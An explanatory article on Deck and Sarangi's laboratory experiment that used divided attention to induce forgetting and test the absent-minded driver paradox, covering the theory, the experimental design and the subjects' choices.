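# Deck and Sarangi's laboratory experiment on forgetting and the absent-minded driver

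## The absent-minded driver: deciding in advance and deciding at the exit

In a laboratory experiment with 54 students, the economists Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi tested the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory, using a distracting second task to make people forget choices they had made moments before. On the versions of the puzzle that matter most to theorists, over half of the students left an imaginary highway at its first exit while distracted, but chose to stay on it when they made one unhurried choice for the whole trip. The study appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in 2009 as "Inducing imperfect recall in the lab"; the design details and numbers here come from the full working paper, *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006).

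Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) posed the puzzle in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar late at night, planning the trip home. Home is off the second highway exit and is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and a driver who passes both exits ends up at a motel, worth 1. At either exit, the driver cannot tell which one it is or remember whether an exit has already gone by. The driver knows all of this in the bar, including that the memory lapse will happen. Deck and Sarangi call each version of the problem a map and write it (a, b, c), where a is the payoff at the first exit, b at the second and c at the end of the road. The original problem is the map (0, 4, 1).

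A decision-maker has imperfect recall if they forget something they earlier knew or did. For example, someone might see how a coin landed and forget the result before a later choice, but still know that they are making the later choice. Absent-mindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which a person, like the driver, cannot tell whether they have already faced the present decision. Game theorists describe this using information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. A problem involves absent-mindedness when a single information set contains two situations, one of which leads to the other.

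The driver might be said to decide at two moments in the story. At the planning stage, in the bar, the driver chooses a rule to follow at every exit. At the action stage, the driver is at an exit and must choose without knowing which exit it is.

A driver who cannot randomise has only two pure strategies, "exit" and "stay", each of which fixes the same action for both exits. Neither gets the driver home. "Exit" takes the car off the road at the first exit and earns 0, while "stay" leads to the motel and earns 1, so the best plan is to stay. A car that follows this plan passes both exits on every trip, so when the driver comes to an exit, it seems reasonable to assign a probability of one half to its being the first and one half to its being the second. Exiting is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and staying is worth 1, so the driver would rather exit.

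This looks like time inconsistency, in which a person's judgment of what is best changes between planning and acting, though their preferences haven't changed and they have learned nothing unexpected. The driver knew in the bar that they would reach an exit, so reaching one is no surprise. Piccione and Rubinstein attributed the problem to a conflict between two principles that both seem sound. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless their preferences or information change. The second is that a person should always do whatever maximises expected payoff given their current beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also noticed that the argument for exiting undermines itself, because a driver convinced by it would have left at the first exit. This exit must therefore be the first, where it is better to stay on the road.

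The paradox doesn't depend on these particular numbers. "Stay" is the best pure plan whenever c is greater than a. Once the driver is at an exit and thinks it equally likely to be either one, leaving looks better whenever the average of a and b is greater than c. Deck and Sarangi call a map that meets both conditions a paradox map.

### The best plan for a driver who can randomise

Tossing a coin helps the driver if he does it at each exit, but not if he does it once before setting out. A mixed strategy uses one random draw, made in advance, to pick a pure strategy for the whole journey. Its expected payoff is an average of the pure strategies' payoffs, 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1. A behavioural strategy randomises afresh at each exit with the same probability. A driver who tosses a fair coin at every exit gets home on a quarter of all trips and reaches the motel on another quarter,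 for an average payoff of 1.25.

Write p for the exit probability, the chance of exiting at any one exit. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability p, at the second with probability (1 − p)p, and at neither with probability (1 − p)². The expected payoff in the bar is therefore

V(p) = pa + (1 − p)pb + (1 − p)²c.

Its slope is a + b − 2c − 2p(b − c). When b is greater than c the curve has a single peak, at the point where the slope is zero:

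p = (a + b − 2c) / (2(b − c)).

(If the formula gives a negative number, the best plan is never to exit; if it gives a number above 1, the best plan is always to exit.) For the map (0, 4, 1), the formula gives p = 2/6 = 1/3. The driver then gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9, so the plan is worth 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3. On every paradox map, the best exit probability is above zero, and it is below one half because a is less than c.

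Tossing a coin helps the driver only because the driver is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, crediting a 1957 paper by John Isbell, that without absent-mindedness some pure strategy always does at least as well as any behavioural one. In those problems the payoff is a straight-line function of the probability chosen at each information set, so it is highest at one end of the line. The driver's p enters the calculation twice on the same trip, which makes the payoff a curve that can peak between the ends.

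### Choosing again at the exit

Randomising makes the driver richer, but Piccione and Rubinstein showed that it does not remove the conflict. Let α be the probability that the driver, standing at an exit, gives to its being the first. Suppose the driver now reconsiders p and expects the new value to apply here and at the second exit too, if that is still to come. On the map (0, 4, 1) the expected payoff is

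α[4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²] + (1 − α)[4p + (1 − p)].

The first bracket is V(p), the value of a journey with both exits ahead. The second is the value of a journey with only the second exit left, where leaving is better. Holding α fixed and maximising over p gives p = (3 − α)/(6α), as long as that is no more than 1. This agrees with the planned 1/3 only if α = 1, meaning the driver is certain of being at the first exit. Such certainty is hard to defend, because a driver who follows the plan reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Over many trips, 3/5 of the exits the driver reaches are therefore first exits. With α = 3/5 the formula gives p = 2/3, twice the probability planned in the bar.

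The driver's revision does not end there, because a driver who exits more often reaches the second exit less often and ought to revise α as well. Beliefs consistent with an exit probability p satisfy α = 1/(2 − p). Substituting this into the formula gives p = (5 − 3p)/6, so p = 5/9. This is the only time-consistent strategy, meaning the only exit probability that a driver at an exit would not want to change. Evaluated from the bar, however, it is worth only 32/27, about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the optimal plan.

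Holding α fixed while p varies is the suspect step. The driver treats "I am at the second exit" as a settled fact about the world, although its probability depends on the rule under review. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, states of the world do not depend on what one does. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledged this problem and suggested that one way out would be to give up maximising expected payoff on such beliefs.

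### Replies from Aumann, Hart and Perry and from Gilboa

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the considerations at the two stages differ but denied that any inconsistency follows. They disputed the assumption that a driver at one exit can re-choose p for both. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, quote the premises that Aumann and colleagues used instead. A driver at one exit determines the action only there, "and not at the other intersection", where the driver isn't. The same reasoning holds at both exits, and the driver knows this. Because of the absent-mindedness, the driver can coordinate the two choices only at the planning stage.

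Under these premises, a driver who planned on 1/3 assumes an exit probability of 1/3 at the other exit and decides only what to do at this one. With α = 3/5, leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Staying is worth 2 if this is the first exit (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 if it is the second, which makes 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two are equal, the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan.

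The equality is no accident of the numbers. Let q be the exit probability at the other exit and let beliefs match it, so that α = 1/(2 − q). The gain from leaving here instead of staying works out as

(a + b − 2c − 2q(b − c)) / (2 − q),

and the numerator is exactly the slope of V at q. Where the planning curve is flat, the driver at the exit is indifferent. Piccione and Rubinstein had in fact proved a general version in their original article, under the name of the modified multiself approach: if each momentary "self" treats the choices of the others as fixed, an optimal plan always survives. What they would not grant was that this is the only correct way to reason.

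The result depends on the driver having the right beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein considered another rule, under which the driver first assigns probabilities to whole trips and then divides each trip's probability equally among the exits reached on it. For the plan of 1/3, this makes α equal to 2/3. Staying then beats leaving, by 5/3 to 4/3, so plan and action no longer agree. They did not claim to know which rule was right, but they showed that the trip-based rule can lead a person to accept bets that lose money on average.

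The premise about coordination matters when a problem has more than one rule that a driver at an exit has no reason to abandon. In the forum post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) discusses an example from Aumann and colleagues with three exits, worth 7, 0 and 22, and a road's end worth 2. The best plan is to always exit, which guarantees 7. Exiting with probability 1/2 is worth only 6.5 at the start, but a driver at an exit has no reason to deviate from that rule either. Evaluated at an exit, it is worth 50/7, slightly more than 7. Aumann and colleagues answered that the driver cannot choose between such rules on the road, since coordination happens only beforehand. dadadarren calls this answer ad hoc, with some justification. The difficulty does not arise in two-exit maps where b is the largest payoff, because V has a single peak.

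It may still seem odd that the plan should be worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit the driver was bound to reach. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, isolated this effect by taking away the driver's control. A passenger with the same bad memory rides in a car that leaves the road at each exit with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger should put it at 1/3, despite having learned nothing. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car reaches the end is therefore a bad purchase at the start and a good one at an exit. Even so, the passenger's plan does not change, because "buy a ticket at each exit" already has a positive expected value of $5 at the start. Valuing one's prospects differently does not by itself change what one ought to do.

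Itzhak Gilboa went further and argued that the problem was badly posed. His *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) proposes formulating decision problems so that no information set contains two decisions on one path. The driver becomes two agents with the same payoffs. Chance decides which agent acts at the first exit, neither knows which position they have drawn, and each acts at most once. In the game's only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each exits with probability 1/3. According to Deck and Sarangi's summary of the debate, Barton Lipman showed that Gilboa's model and that of Aumann and colleagues reduce to the same calculation.

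Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that two agents fairly represent one forgetful person. Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always stays on the road. Half the time the agent who stays comes first and the pair gets home, so the expected payoff is 2, more than a single driver can get from any strategy. Their larger objection was that splitting the driver into two agents rules out, by definition, any control over what he does at a later exit, when whether he has that control was the question in dispute.

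Piccione and Rubinstein gave all their critics much the same answer. They agreed that the paradox disappears once specific assumptions remove the ambiguities in the model, but their critics had not chosen the same assumptions. If a change of mind affects only the present exit, an exit probability of 1/3 is consistent; if the driver expects to follow the new rule at the next exit too, only 5/9 is. Critics had called control over the other exit a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein asked why a driver who will face identical circumstances again should treat a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence about later behaviour. They never disputed that anyone able to commit in advance should commit to 1/3. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, have since reached a different optimum at the exit, continuing with probability about 0.53 and so exiting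 with probability about 0.47.

The agreement between plan and action that Aumann and colleagues found depends on the driver being able to randomise, so the replies leave the original puzzle largely unresolved for a driver who can't. Wei Dai observes in the forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* that no choice passes their test when only pure strategies are allowed. If the driver would stay on the road at the other exit, leaving at this one is worth 2 and staying on is worth 1. If the driver would leave at the other exit, this must be the first exit, and staying on leads home. Piccione and Rubinstein held that the paradox appears at full strength in this case, and saw no reason why a definition of rational choice should have to let the driver randomise. Deck and Sarangi set out to test this same case.

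## How the experiment made people forget, and whether they did

To put real people in the driver's position, an experimenter has to make them forget whether they did anything a moment ago. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that this is "impossible to induce (or control for)" with the standard methods of experimental economics. They thought that drugging the subjects might work, but did not try it. Deck and Sarangi mention two other possibilities in a footnote, hypnosis and "a series of swift blows to the head", before proposing a different method. In the abstract of their 2006 working paper, they wrote that others had claimed absent-mindedness was "impossible" to achieve in a controlled environment. In *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*, Deck and Sarangi (2009) changed the word to "difficult".

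### Two people in the driver's place

Because Huck and Müller could not make one person forget, they tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem with pairs of people. Neither partner knew which exit their choice applied to or whether the other had already acted, so both were as ignorant of their position as the driver, although neither had forgotten anything.

In one version of Huck and Müller's experiment, published in the *International Game Theory Review* in 2002, subjects repeatedly changed partners at random. Their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which each person exits with the probability that a single driver would choose in the bar. In the other version, partners stayed together, and pairs learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other staying on the road. A single driver cannot do this, so the fixed pairs' behaviour is weak evidence of what a forgetful person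 would do alone.

Deck and Sarangi objected that a second person brings in motives the driver doesn't have. Someone who exits is gambling with a partner's money as well as their own, and many experiments have found that people care about what others earn. Deck and Sarangi also cited work by Cooper and Van Huyck suggesting that subjects like to leave other people a decision to make. In a two-person team, staying on the road leaves the partner a decision and exiting may not, so subjects might exit less often than they would alone.

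It is hard to say how much this matters. With changing partners, Huck and Müller's subjects behaved much as theory predicts for people who care only about their own payoff, so there is no obvious sign of the bias. But Huck and Müller did not ask anyone for a plan in advance, so there is nothing to compare with the choices at the exits.

### Divided attention

Deck and Sarangi borrowed a method from psychology called divided attention. People who deal with two things at once later remember less about each. The loss appears both in free recall, where an experimenter asks an open question about what someone remembers, and in cued recall, where the experimenter asks whether they saw a particular item. It is similar in size whether the two things reach the person through the same sense or different ones, and it is not simply due to each getting less time. In *The effects of divided attention at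 encoding* (encoding is the stage at which a person takes in information), Greene and Naveh-Benjamin (2021) describe such effects on later memory as widely documented.

The method was suitable because distracted people can still act on what they see. A subject can read three payoffs, pick an action and remember almost nothing about the payoffs or the choice. Hypnosis or drugs might also have made subjects forget, but it would have been difficult to treat their choices as considered.

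In psychology, "absentmindedness" means forgetting caused by a failure to pay attention, which Schacter (2022) distinguishes from transience, the loss of information over time. In game theory, the cause of the forgetting does not matter. Deck and Sarangi tried to produce absentmindedness in the game theorists' sense by making people forget through inattention.

### Thirty periods of five seconds

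The 54 subjects were undergraduates at the University of Arkansas. Deck and Sarangi deliberately ran the experiment in lively places such as the student union, instead of the quiet computer rooms economists usually use, and gave each subject a handheld computer. A session took 10 to 15 minutes. Subjects read two pages of instructions and took a quiz that asked them to work out the payoffs for a made-up series of choices. The experimenters checked their answers before letting them begin.

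The decision phase had 30 periods of five seconds each, so it lasted two and a half minutes. In each period, the left side of the screen showed a map and the right side showed one of the letters A, B, C or D. The subject had to tap "exit" or "stay" for the map and tap the matching letter. Each correct letter earned $0.10. Deck and Sarangi used money to split subjects' attention, whereas psychologists often use instructions, and they set the rewards so that the two tasks would pay about the same on average. They chose five seconds after pilot runs with periods of four, five and six. A longer period would have given subjects time to concentrate on memorising the map.

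There were 15 maps, and each appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The choice at the first viewing applied to exit 1 and the choice at the second viewing to exit 2. Subjects knew this rule but did not know how many periods there would be. Payoffs were whole dollar amounts from $1 to $5, which made the maps easy to confuse. Subjects who failed to choose in time earned nothing for that map.

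The map (1, 5, 2) is the original driver problem with 1 added to every payoff. The first 31 subjects first saw it in period 10. To know that they were at exit 1, they had to be sure that it was not one of the seven maps they had already seen, which included (2, 5, 1), the same three numbers in reverse. A subject who tapped "exit" got $1. For a subject who tapped "stay", the payoff depended on the choice in period 18, when the map came back with no sign that it was a repeat. "Exit" was now worth $5 and "stay" was worth $2. In the 40 seconds between, the subject had made choices on seven other maps, including (2, 5, 3), (1, 5, 4) and (1, 4, 3). The other 23 subjects saw the map in periods 16 and 25, because Deck and Sarangi changed the order of some maps to guard against timing effects.

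Subjects who had exited in period 10 still had to make a choice in period 18, although it could no longer affect their payoff. This kept the number of periods and viewings the same for everyone. In the original story, a driver who takes the first exit never reaches the second, but the incentives are the same because a subject can disregard the viewings at which the choice has no effect. For someone who exits with probability p, first viewings make up 1/(2 − p) of the viewings at which the choice matters, the same share as for the driver.

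At the end, each subject drew a ball from a bingo cage to select one decision period, and Deck and Sarangi paid the result for the map shown in that period. They also paid for every correct letter and every correct answer in the memory test that followed, and for one choice from the programming phase, in which subjects made a single choice for both exits. The average payment was $12.85, including $2.50 for taking part.

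### Attention and understanding

Most subjects worked on both tasks, which was necessary for their attention to be divided. The great majority matched at least 25 of the 30 letters, and subjects failed to make a map choice only 4.5% of the time. Nearly a third of those failures came in the first three periods, and one person accounted for 23% of them. Most subjects had a routine, as 48% dealt with the map first in at least nine periods out of ten and 22% dealt with the letter first at least that often. Subjects made 63% of map choices within three seconds.

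Fast choices might have been thoughtless, so Deck and Sarangi included six maps that required no memory. On three of them, the largest payoff was at the first exit, and a subject only had to exit at the first viewing to get it. Someone tapping at random would do this on all three maps 12.5% of the time. On the other three, the largest payoff was at the end of the road, and the subject had to stay at both viewings. Someone tapping at random would do this on all three maps 1.6% of the time, but about 41% of subjects did. Subjects did far better than chance on both kinds of map, even though Deck and Sarangi counted every missed choice as a mistake.

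This is good evidence that subjects were reading the payoffs. It also shows how error-prone their choices were, since nearly 60% of subjects chose wrongly at least once on the three maps where they only had to keep driving.

### The memory test

After the decision phase, subjects saw 16 maps one at a time, with no time limit and no letters to match. Eight had appeared in the decision phase and eight were new. Subjects labelled each map "seen" or "new" and earned $0.25 for each correct answer. They had known about this test from the start, which gave them another reason to remember the maps.

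Deck and Sarangi left two of the familiar maps out of the analysis, those shown in periods 1 and 30, because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a series. On the remaining 14, subjects averaged 7.53 correct answers, where guessing would give 7. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of scores with the one guessing would produce, found no significant difference. A t-test, which compares only the averages, found a significant difference (p = 0.019). Deck and Sarangi put the first result in their main text and the second in a footnote.

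The t-test is more informative here because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is not very sensitive to a small shift in the average, especially when the scores are whole numbers. Failing to detect a difference also does not prove that subjects were guessing. They probably remembered something, but very little. A person who knew the answer for one map and guessed the other thirteen would average 7.5.

Subjects were right about 63% of the familiar maps but only 45% of the new ones. (With six familiar maps and eight new ones, those rates imply an average of about 7.4 correct answers, and Deck and Sarangi do not explain the difference from 7.53.) Subjects therefore answered "seen" for 63% of the maps they had seen and 55% of those they hadn't. Deck and Sarangi describe the second figure as false memory, a tendency to believe one has come across something when one has not.

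It is less clear that divided attention caused the forgetting. Every subject had to match letters, so there was no undistracted group for comparison. One subject ignored the letters completely, hoping to do better on the memory test, and scored 8 out of 16 on it. Across all subjects, letter-matching and memory scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.15, p = 0.27). Seeing very similar maps only briefly may have been enough to make people forget. The cause hardly matters for the driver problem, as long as the subjects did forget.

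The memory test came after the choices, so it did not directly measure whether subjects knew, while choosing, that they had seen a map before. Deck and Sarangi argue that the test overstates what subjects knew at the exits, because they had seen each map twice by the time of the test but only once before reaching the second exit. Subjects also had unlimited time for the test and nothing else to do during it.

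Other features of the test could have made subjects look more forgetful than they were. A subject might have recognised a map at its second viewing and lost track of it by the end, through what Schacter calls transience or through confusion with later maps. The extra delay was modest in some cases. For the first 31 subjects, the decision phase ended a minute after the second viewing of (1, 5, 2), which came 40 seconds after the first. A larger concern is that remembering could not improve a subject's choices on five of the six familiar maps in the analysis. The exception was (1, 5, 2), the only one with its largest payoff at the second exit. Subjects who saved their effort for maps where remembering helped would have looked more forgetful in this test than they were on those maps. Deck and Sarangi note that a sizable number of subjects recognised (1, 5, 2), although it may have helped that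 it uses the same numbers as (2, 5, 1), the map from period 1, which 93% recognised.

The 2006 paper's title refers to absent-mindedness, and the 2009 article's title refers to imperfect recall. The memory test fits imperfect recall better because it measures whether people forgot the maps. Their choices are the only evidence of whether they knew which exit they were at.

### Choices at the first and second viewing

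On any map with its largest payoff at the second exit, a subject who could tell the two viewings apart could earn the most by staying the first time and exiting the second. The instructions explained this with an example. If many subjects had known which viewing they were at, exits would have been much more common at the second. Deck and Sarangi did not compare exit rates between the two viewings, but the rates below come from adding up the percentages in their table of choices. They cover six maps on which memory mattered and the 48 to 52 subjects who made both choices on each.

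| Map | Exited at first viewing | Exited at second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 2) | 65% | 65% |
| (2, 5, 3) | 77% | 71% |
| (3, 5, 1) | 69% | 69% |
| (2, 4, 1) | 65% | 67% |
| (1, 4, 3) | 36% | 42% |
| (2, 5, 4) | 64% | 62% |

The average over the six maps is 63% at both viewings. The first two rows are the paradox maps. On one of them, subjects exited slightly less often at the second viewing than at the first.

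The second column needs care because anyone who had already exited had nothing at stake the second time. The choices of those who had stayed are more revealing. On (1, 5, 2), about 18 subjects had stayed, and each could now collect $5 by tapping "exit". Only about 7 did, and the other 11 drove on to the $2 at the end of the road. On (2, 5, 3), about 6 out of 12 took the second exit. These numbers are small, but nearly all of these subjects would have exited if they had remembered staying.

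Subjects with perfect memories could have produced the same pattern if they had misunderstood the rule about viewings. This is unlikely for most subjects, because the quiz required them to combine two choices on the same map into one payoff.

Even without remembering any maps, subjects could have used the passing of time as a clue to whether a map had appeared before. Eight of the first ten periods showed a map for the first time, but only one of the last ten did. For the maps with the largest payoff at the second exit, Deck and Sarangi found no relation in periods 6 to 30 between how late a map appeared and how many subjects exited (p = 0.95). So there is little sign that subjects used this clue either.

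The subjects' choices give better evidence than the memory test does that most of them did not know which exit they were at, but do not show whether they were aware of not knowing. The driver in the puzzle is uncertain and takes that into account, while a person with a false memory may feel sure that a new map is a repeat and exit for that reason. Deck and Sarangi did not ask subjects where they thought they were. Levati, Uhl and Zultan later asked this in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*.

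## What the subjects did at the exits

Memory mattered on nine of the 15 maps, those with their largest payoff at the second exit. Deck and Sarangi sorted these maps into three classes by comparing the payoff at the end of the road, c, with the payoffs at the exits, a and b:

- On a paradox map, as already described, a < c < (a + b)/2, which sets the best pure plan against the better choice at an exit.
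- On an expected exit map, c < a < b. Either exit pays more than the end of the road, so exiting is both the best pure plan and the better choice at an exit.
- On an expected stay map, (a + b)/2 < c < b. The end of the road pays more than an even gamble between the exits, so both calculations favour staying.

The results cover two maps from each class. Deck and Sarangi left out the other three, (2, 5, 1), (1, 5, 4) and (3, 5, 2), because subjects first saw them in periods 1, 2 and 4. A subject in period 1 can tell that they are at a first exit, and so can a subject in period 2 who sees that the map has changed. People who know where they are cannot be absent-minded, so Deck and Sarangi showed these three maps early.

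### Choices on the six maps

The table shows what subjects chose at the first and second viewing of each map. It includes only subjects who made both choices in time, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Map | Class | Subjects | Stay, stay | Stay, exit | Exit, stay | Exit, exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 2) | Paradox | 51 | 22% | 14% | 14% | 51% |
| (2, 5, 3) | Paradox | 51 | 12% | 12% | 18% | 59% |
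| (3, 5, 1) | Expected exit | 48 | 17% | 15% | 15% | 54% |
| (2, 4, 1) | Expected exit | 52 | 17% | 17% | 15% | 50% |
| (1, 4, 3) | Expected stay | 49 | 43% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| (2, 5, 4) | Expected stay | 50 | 18% | 18% | 20% | 44% |

On (1, 5, 2), the map closest to the original problem, 65% of subjects left at the first exit and got $1, the worst outcome. Another 14% left at the second exit and got $5, and 22% drove to the end and got $2. Subjects averaged about $1.76, less than the $2 each could have got by driving past both exits.

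Deck and Sarangi took this as a clear demonstration of the paradox, because staying was the best pure plan but most subjects left the road, as the driver in the story is tempted to do. In the abstract of the 2009 article they are a little more cautious, calling the behaviour "consistent with" a large share of subjects falling prey to the paradox.

They supported this reading with chi-squared tests against random choice. Their reported p-values match a test that expects a quarter of subjects in each of the table's four patterns. The result was significant on all six maps, with p below 0.001 on the paradox and expected exit maps, 0.029 on (1, 4, 3) and 0.022 on (2, 5, 4).

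These tests make it unlikely that subjects were tapping at random, but they don't test specifically for frequent exiting. Subjects who tended to repeat their choices would also produce a significant result. Between 62% and 73% of subjects made the same choice at both viewings, compared with the 50% expected from random tapping. Someone who can't tell the exits apart would naturally repeat a choice, because the same payoffs and the same way of choosing lead to the same answer. At the first viewing of (1, 5, 2), 33 of 51 subjects exited, which is barely distinguishable from chance (p is about 0.05). The evidence for frequent exiting is much stronger on (2, 5, 3), where 39 of 51 exited.

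### Exit rates and the theory

The next table compares the first-viewing exit rates with two benchmarks. One is the best plan for a driver who can randomise, which Aumann and colleagues say the driver should also follow at an exit. The other is the action-stage rule, under which a driver at an exit chooses again for both exits, with beliefs that match the new choice. Deck and Sarangi calculated only the best plans, and the action-stage figures are added here. Wherever the best plan mixes exiting and staying, the chance of staying is a third lower under the action-stage rule. On (1, 5, 2), for example, it is 4/9 instead of 2/3. The equations that Levati and colleagues derived for this design, in which everyone sees each map twice, give the same figures.

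| Map | Best plan | Action-stage rule | Exited at first viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 2) | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| (2, 5, 3) | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| (3, 5, 1) | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| (2, 4, 1) | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| (1, 4, 3) | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| (2, 5, 4) | 0% | 0% | 64% |

Deck and Sarangi reject the hypothesis that subjects followed the best plan on both paradox maps (p < 0.001) and on (3, 5, 1) (p = 0.026), but not on (2, 4, 1) (p = 0.28). They report no test for the expected stay maps, where any exit contradicts a plan of never exiting.

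The rejection on (3, 5, 1) is less damaging than it looks, since the overall exit rate of 69% was close to the predicted 75%. If all 48 subjects had exited with probability 0.75 at each viewing, about three would have stayed both times. Eight did, which accounts for most of the discrepancy. The result counts against the idea that every subject exited at random with the same probability.

The action-stage rule comes closer than the best plan to the subjects' exit rates on the paradox maps, and on (1, 5, 2) the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. But subjects exited far more often than the rule implies on (2, 5, 3), and less often than it implies on the expected exit maps. Both benchmarks predict a lower exit rate on (2, 5, 3) than on the other paradox map, and a much lower one than on the expected exit maps, but (2, 5, 3) had the highest exit rate of all.

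Students can't be expected to work out an exact exit probability in five seconds, and Deck and Sarangi were mainly interested in a driver who cannot randomise. Such a driver, if he thinks the two exits equally likely, would exit on the first four maps in the table and stay on the last two. If mistakes pull the rates partway towards 50%, most subjects should still exit on the first four maps and stay on the last two. The results match this prediction on every map except (2, 5, 4), and this match is the best argument for Deck and Sarangi's reading.

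### The puzzle of (2, 5, 4)

On (2, 5, 4), staying twice guaranteed $4, and an even gamble between the exits was worth $3.50. Yet 64% of subjects took the first exit and got $2. (Deck and Sarangi's text gives 44%, but this leaves out the 20% who exited at the first viewing and stayed at the second.) Subjects earned $2.90 on average.

The map (1, 4, 3) has the same payoffs as (2, 5, 4) less $1 each, and only 36% took its first exit. Adding a dollar to every outcome does not change the best choice for someone who maximises expected payoff, whether they decide in the bar or at an exit. Deck and Sarangi called the behaviour on (2, 5, 4) "perplexing". A gap of this size between two groups of about 50 choices would seldom arise by chance, although it is the most striking of several possible comparisons.

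Risk aversion could account for a small part of the gap. If each extra dollar matters less to a person than the one before, the gamble of exiting is slightly less bad when the payoffs are $2 and $5 than when they are $1 and $4. The gamble is still worse than a certain $4, so risk aversion cannot explain why a majority exited.

The puzzle matters because we can't tell from the other four maps why subjects exited. A subject who compared the average of the exits with the end would exit on all four, but so would one who tapped "exit" just because the largest number was at an exit. The two methods lead to different choices only on the expected stay maps. Subjects' choices fit the first method on (1, 4, 3) and the second on (2, 5, 4). Across both maps, they exited on 50 of 99 first viewings.

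### False memory

Deck and Sarangi suggest that the false memory seen in the memory test could explain this, since subjects might exit at a first viewing believing it was the second.

Subjects need a stronger belief that they are at the second exit to justify leaving on some maps than on others. If the choice is between leaving now and driving to the end, leaving is better on (1, 5, 2) when the chance of being at the second exit is above 1/4, on (2, 5, 3) when it is above 1/3, and on the expected stay maps, (1, 4, 3) and (2, 5, 4), when it is above 2/3. A general tendency to find maps familiar would therefore produce many exits on the paradox maps and fewer on the expected stay maps, but it would affect the two expected stay maps equally. Deck and Sarangi recognised this problem, writing that one would expect false memory "to apply to all of the games".

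Deck and Sarangi also considered whether subjects took a late appearance as a sign that a map was a repeat. But 23 subjects first saw (2, 5, 4) early, in period 6, and first saw (1, 4, 3) late, in period 20. Relying on this clue would have made them exit more on (1, 4, 3), the opposite of the overall result.

Subjects may still have had a narrower kind of false memory. For the first 31 subjects, seven of the 12 periods before (2, 5, 4) had a map with $5 at the second exit, while none of the 11 periods before (1, 4, 3) had one with $4 there. Subjects who only vaguely remembered a 5 in the middle might well have found (2, 5, 4) familiar and (1, 4, 3) new. The memory test included neither map, so we can't tell whether this happened.

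Levati and colleagues did ask subjects where they thought they were, in a later experiment that relied on forgetting in the same way. Subjects guessed the first exit 62.8% of the time. This is evidence against a general tendency to believe one is at the second exit, though these subjects had no time limit and no letters to match.

### The pull of the highest payoff

Subjects may have been drawn to the largest number on the screen. It was at the second exit on all six maps, and "exit" was the button that seemed to lead to it. This would explain why exit rates ranged only from 64% to 77% on five maps whose best plans ranged from 0% to 75%. It also fits Deck and Sarangi's observation that response times varied little with the type of map. Subjects who were weighing the exits against the end might have taken longer when the two were close in value.

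The difficulty is the map (1, 4, 3), where the largest payoff was again at the second exit but most subjects stayed. Perhaps subjects were especially drawn to $5 because it was the highest amount in the experiment. They also exited often on (2, 4, 1), which has no $5, but both its exits pay more than the end. If subjects went for $5 when it was at an exit and otherwise compared the exits with the end, the majority would be on the correct side for all six maps. However, this account was made to fit the results, so only new maps could test it.

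Other evidence for such a pull is thin. In *Temptation and Retirement Accounts*, Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues (2020) adapted the driver problem into a choice between a safe asset worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Of their 27 subjects, 16 planned to take the safe asset and did, while eight planned to take it but then chose the risky one. The researchers suggest temptation as a cause but call their interpretations "highly conjectural". The risky asset was also worth 2 on average, so a person could choose it for good reasons without being tempted.

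### Haste

Subjects had only five seconds to read three payoffs, choose an action and match a letter. If haste causes only random mistakes, it pulls exit rates towards 50%. That could explain why some subjects exited on (1, 4, 3) and why a sizable minority stayed on the maps where exit was expected, but it cannot explain a true majority of exits where staying is better. The 32 exits out of 50 on (2, 5, 4) are not conclusive evidence of such a majority (p is about 0.06 against an even split). But if subjects were guessing on this map, it is unclear why they were not also guessing on (1, 4, 3).

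Haste can also change how people treat risk. In *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017) gave subjects either three or 21 seconds to choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble worth more on average. With three seconds, subjects chose the sure amount more often and made more errors on questions with an obvious answer. Exiting resembles the gamble because it pays either a or b, while staying twice pays c for certain. If haste had the same effect on the drivers, they should have stayed more often on the paradox and expected stay maps. This prediction is uncertain because, as Ball, Katz and colleagues (2023) note in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, studies that burden people's attention have had mixed results.

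More plausibly, hurried subjects may have fallen back on a shortcut such as looking for the largest number. Haste would then be a cause of the pull towards the highest payoff, and the two explanations would predict the same choices. To separate them, an experiment would need to give subjects the same maps without a time limit.

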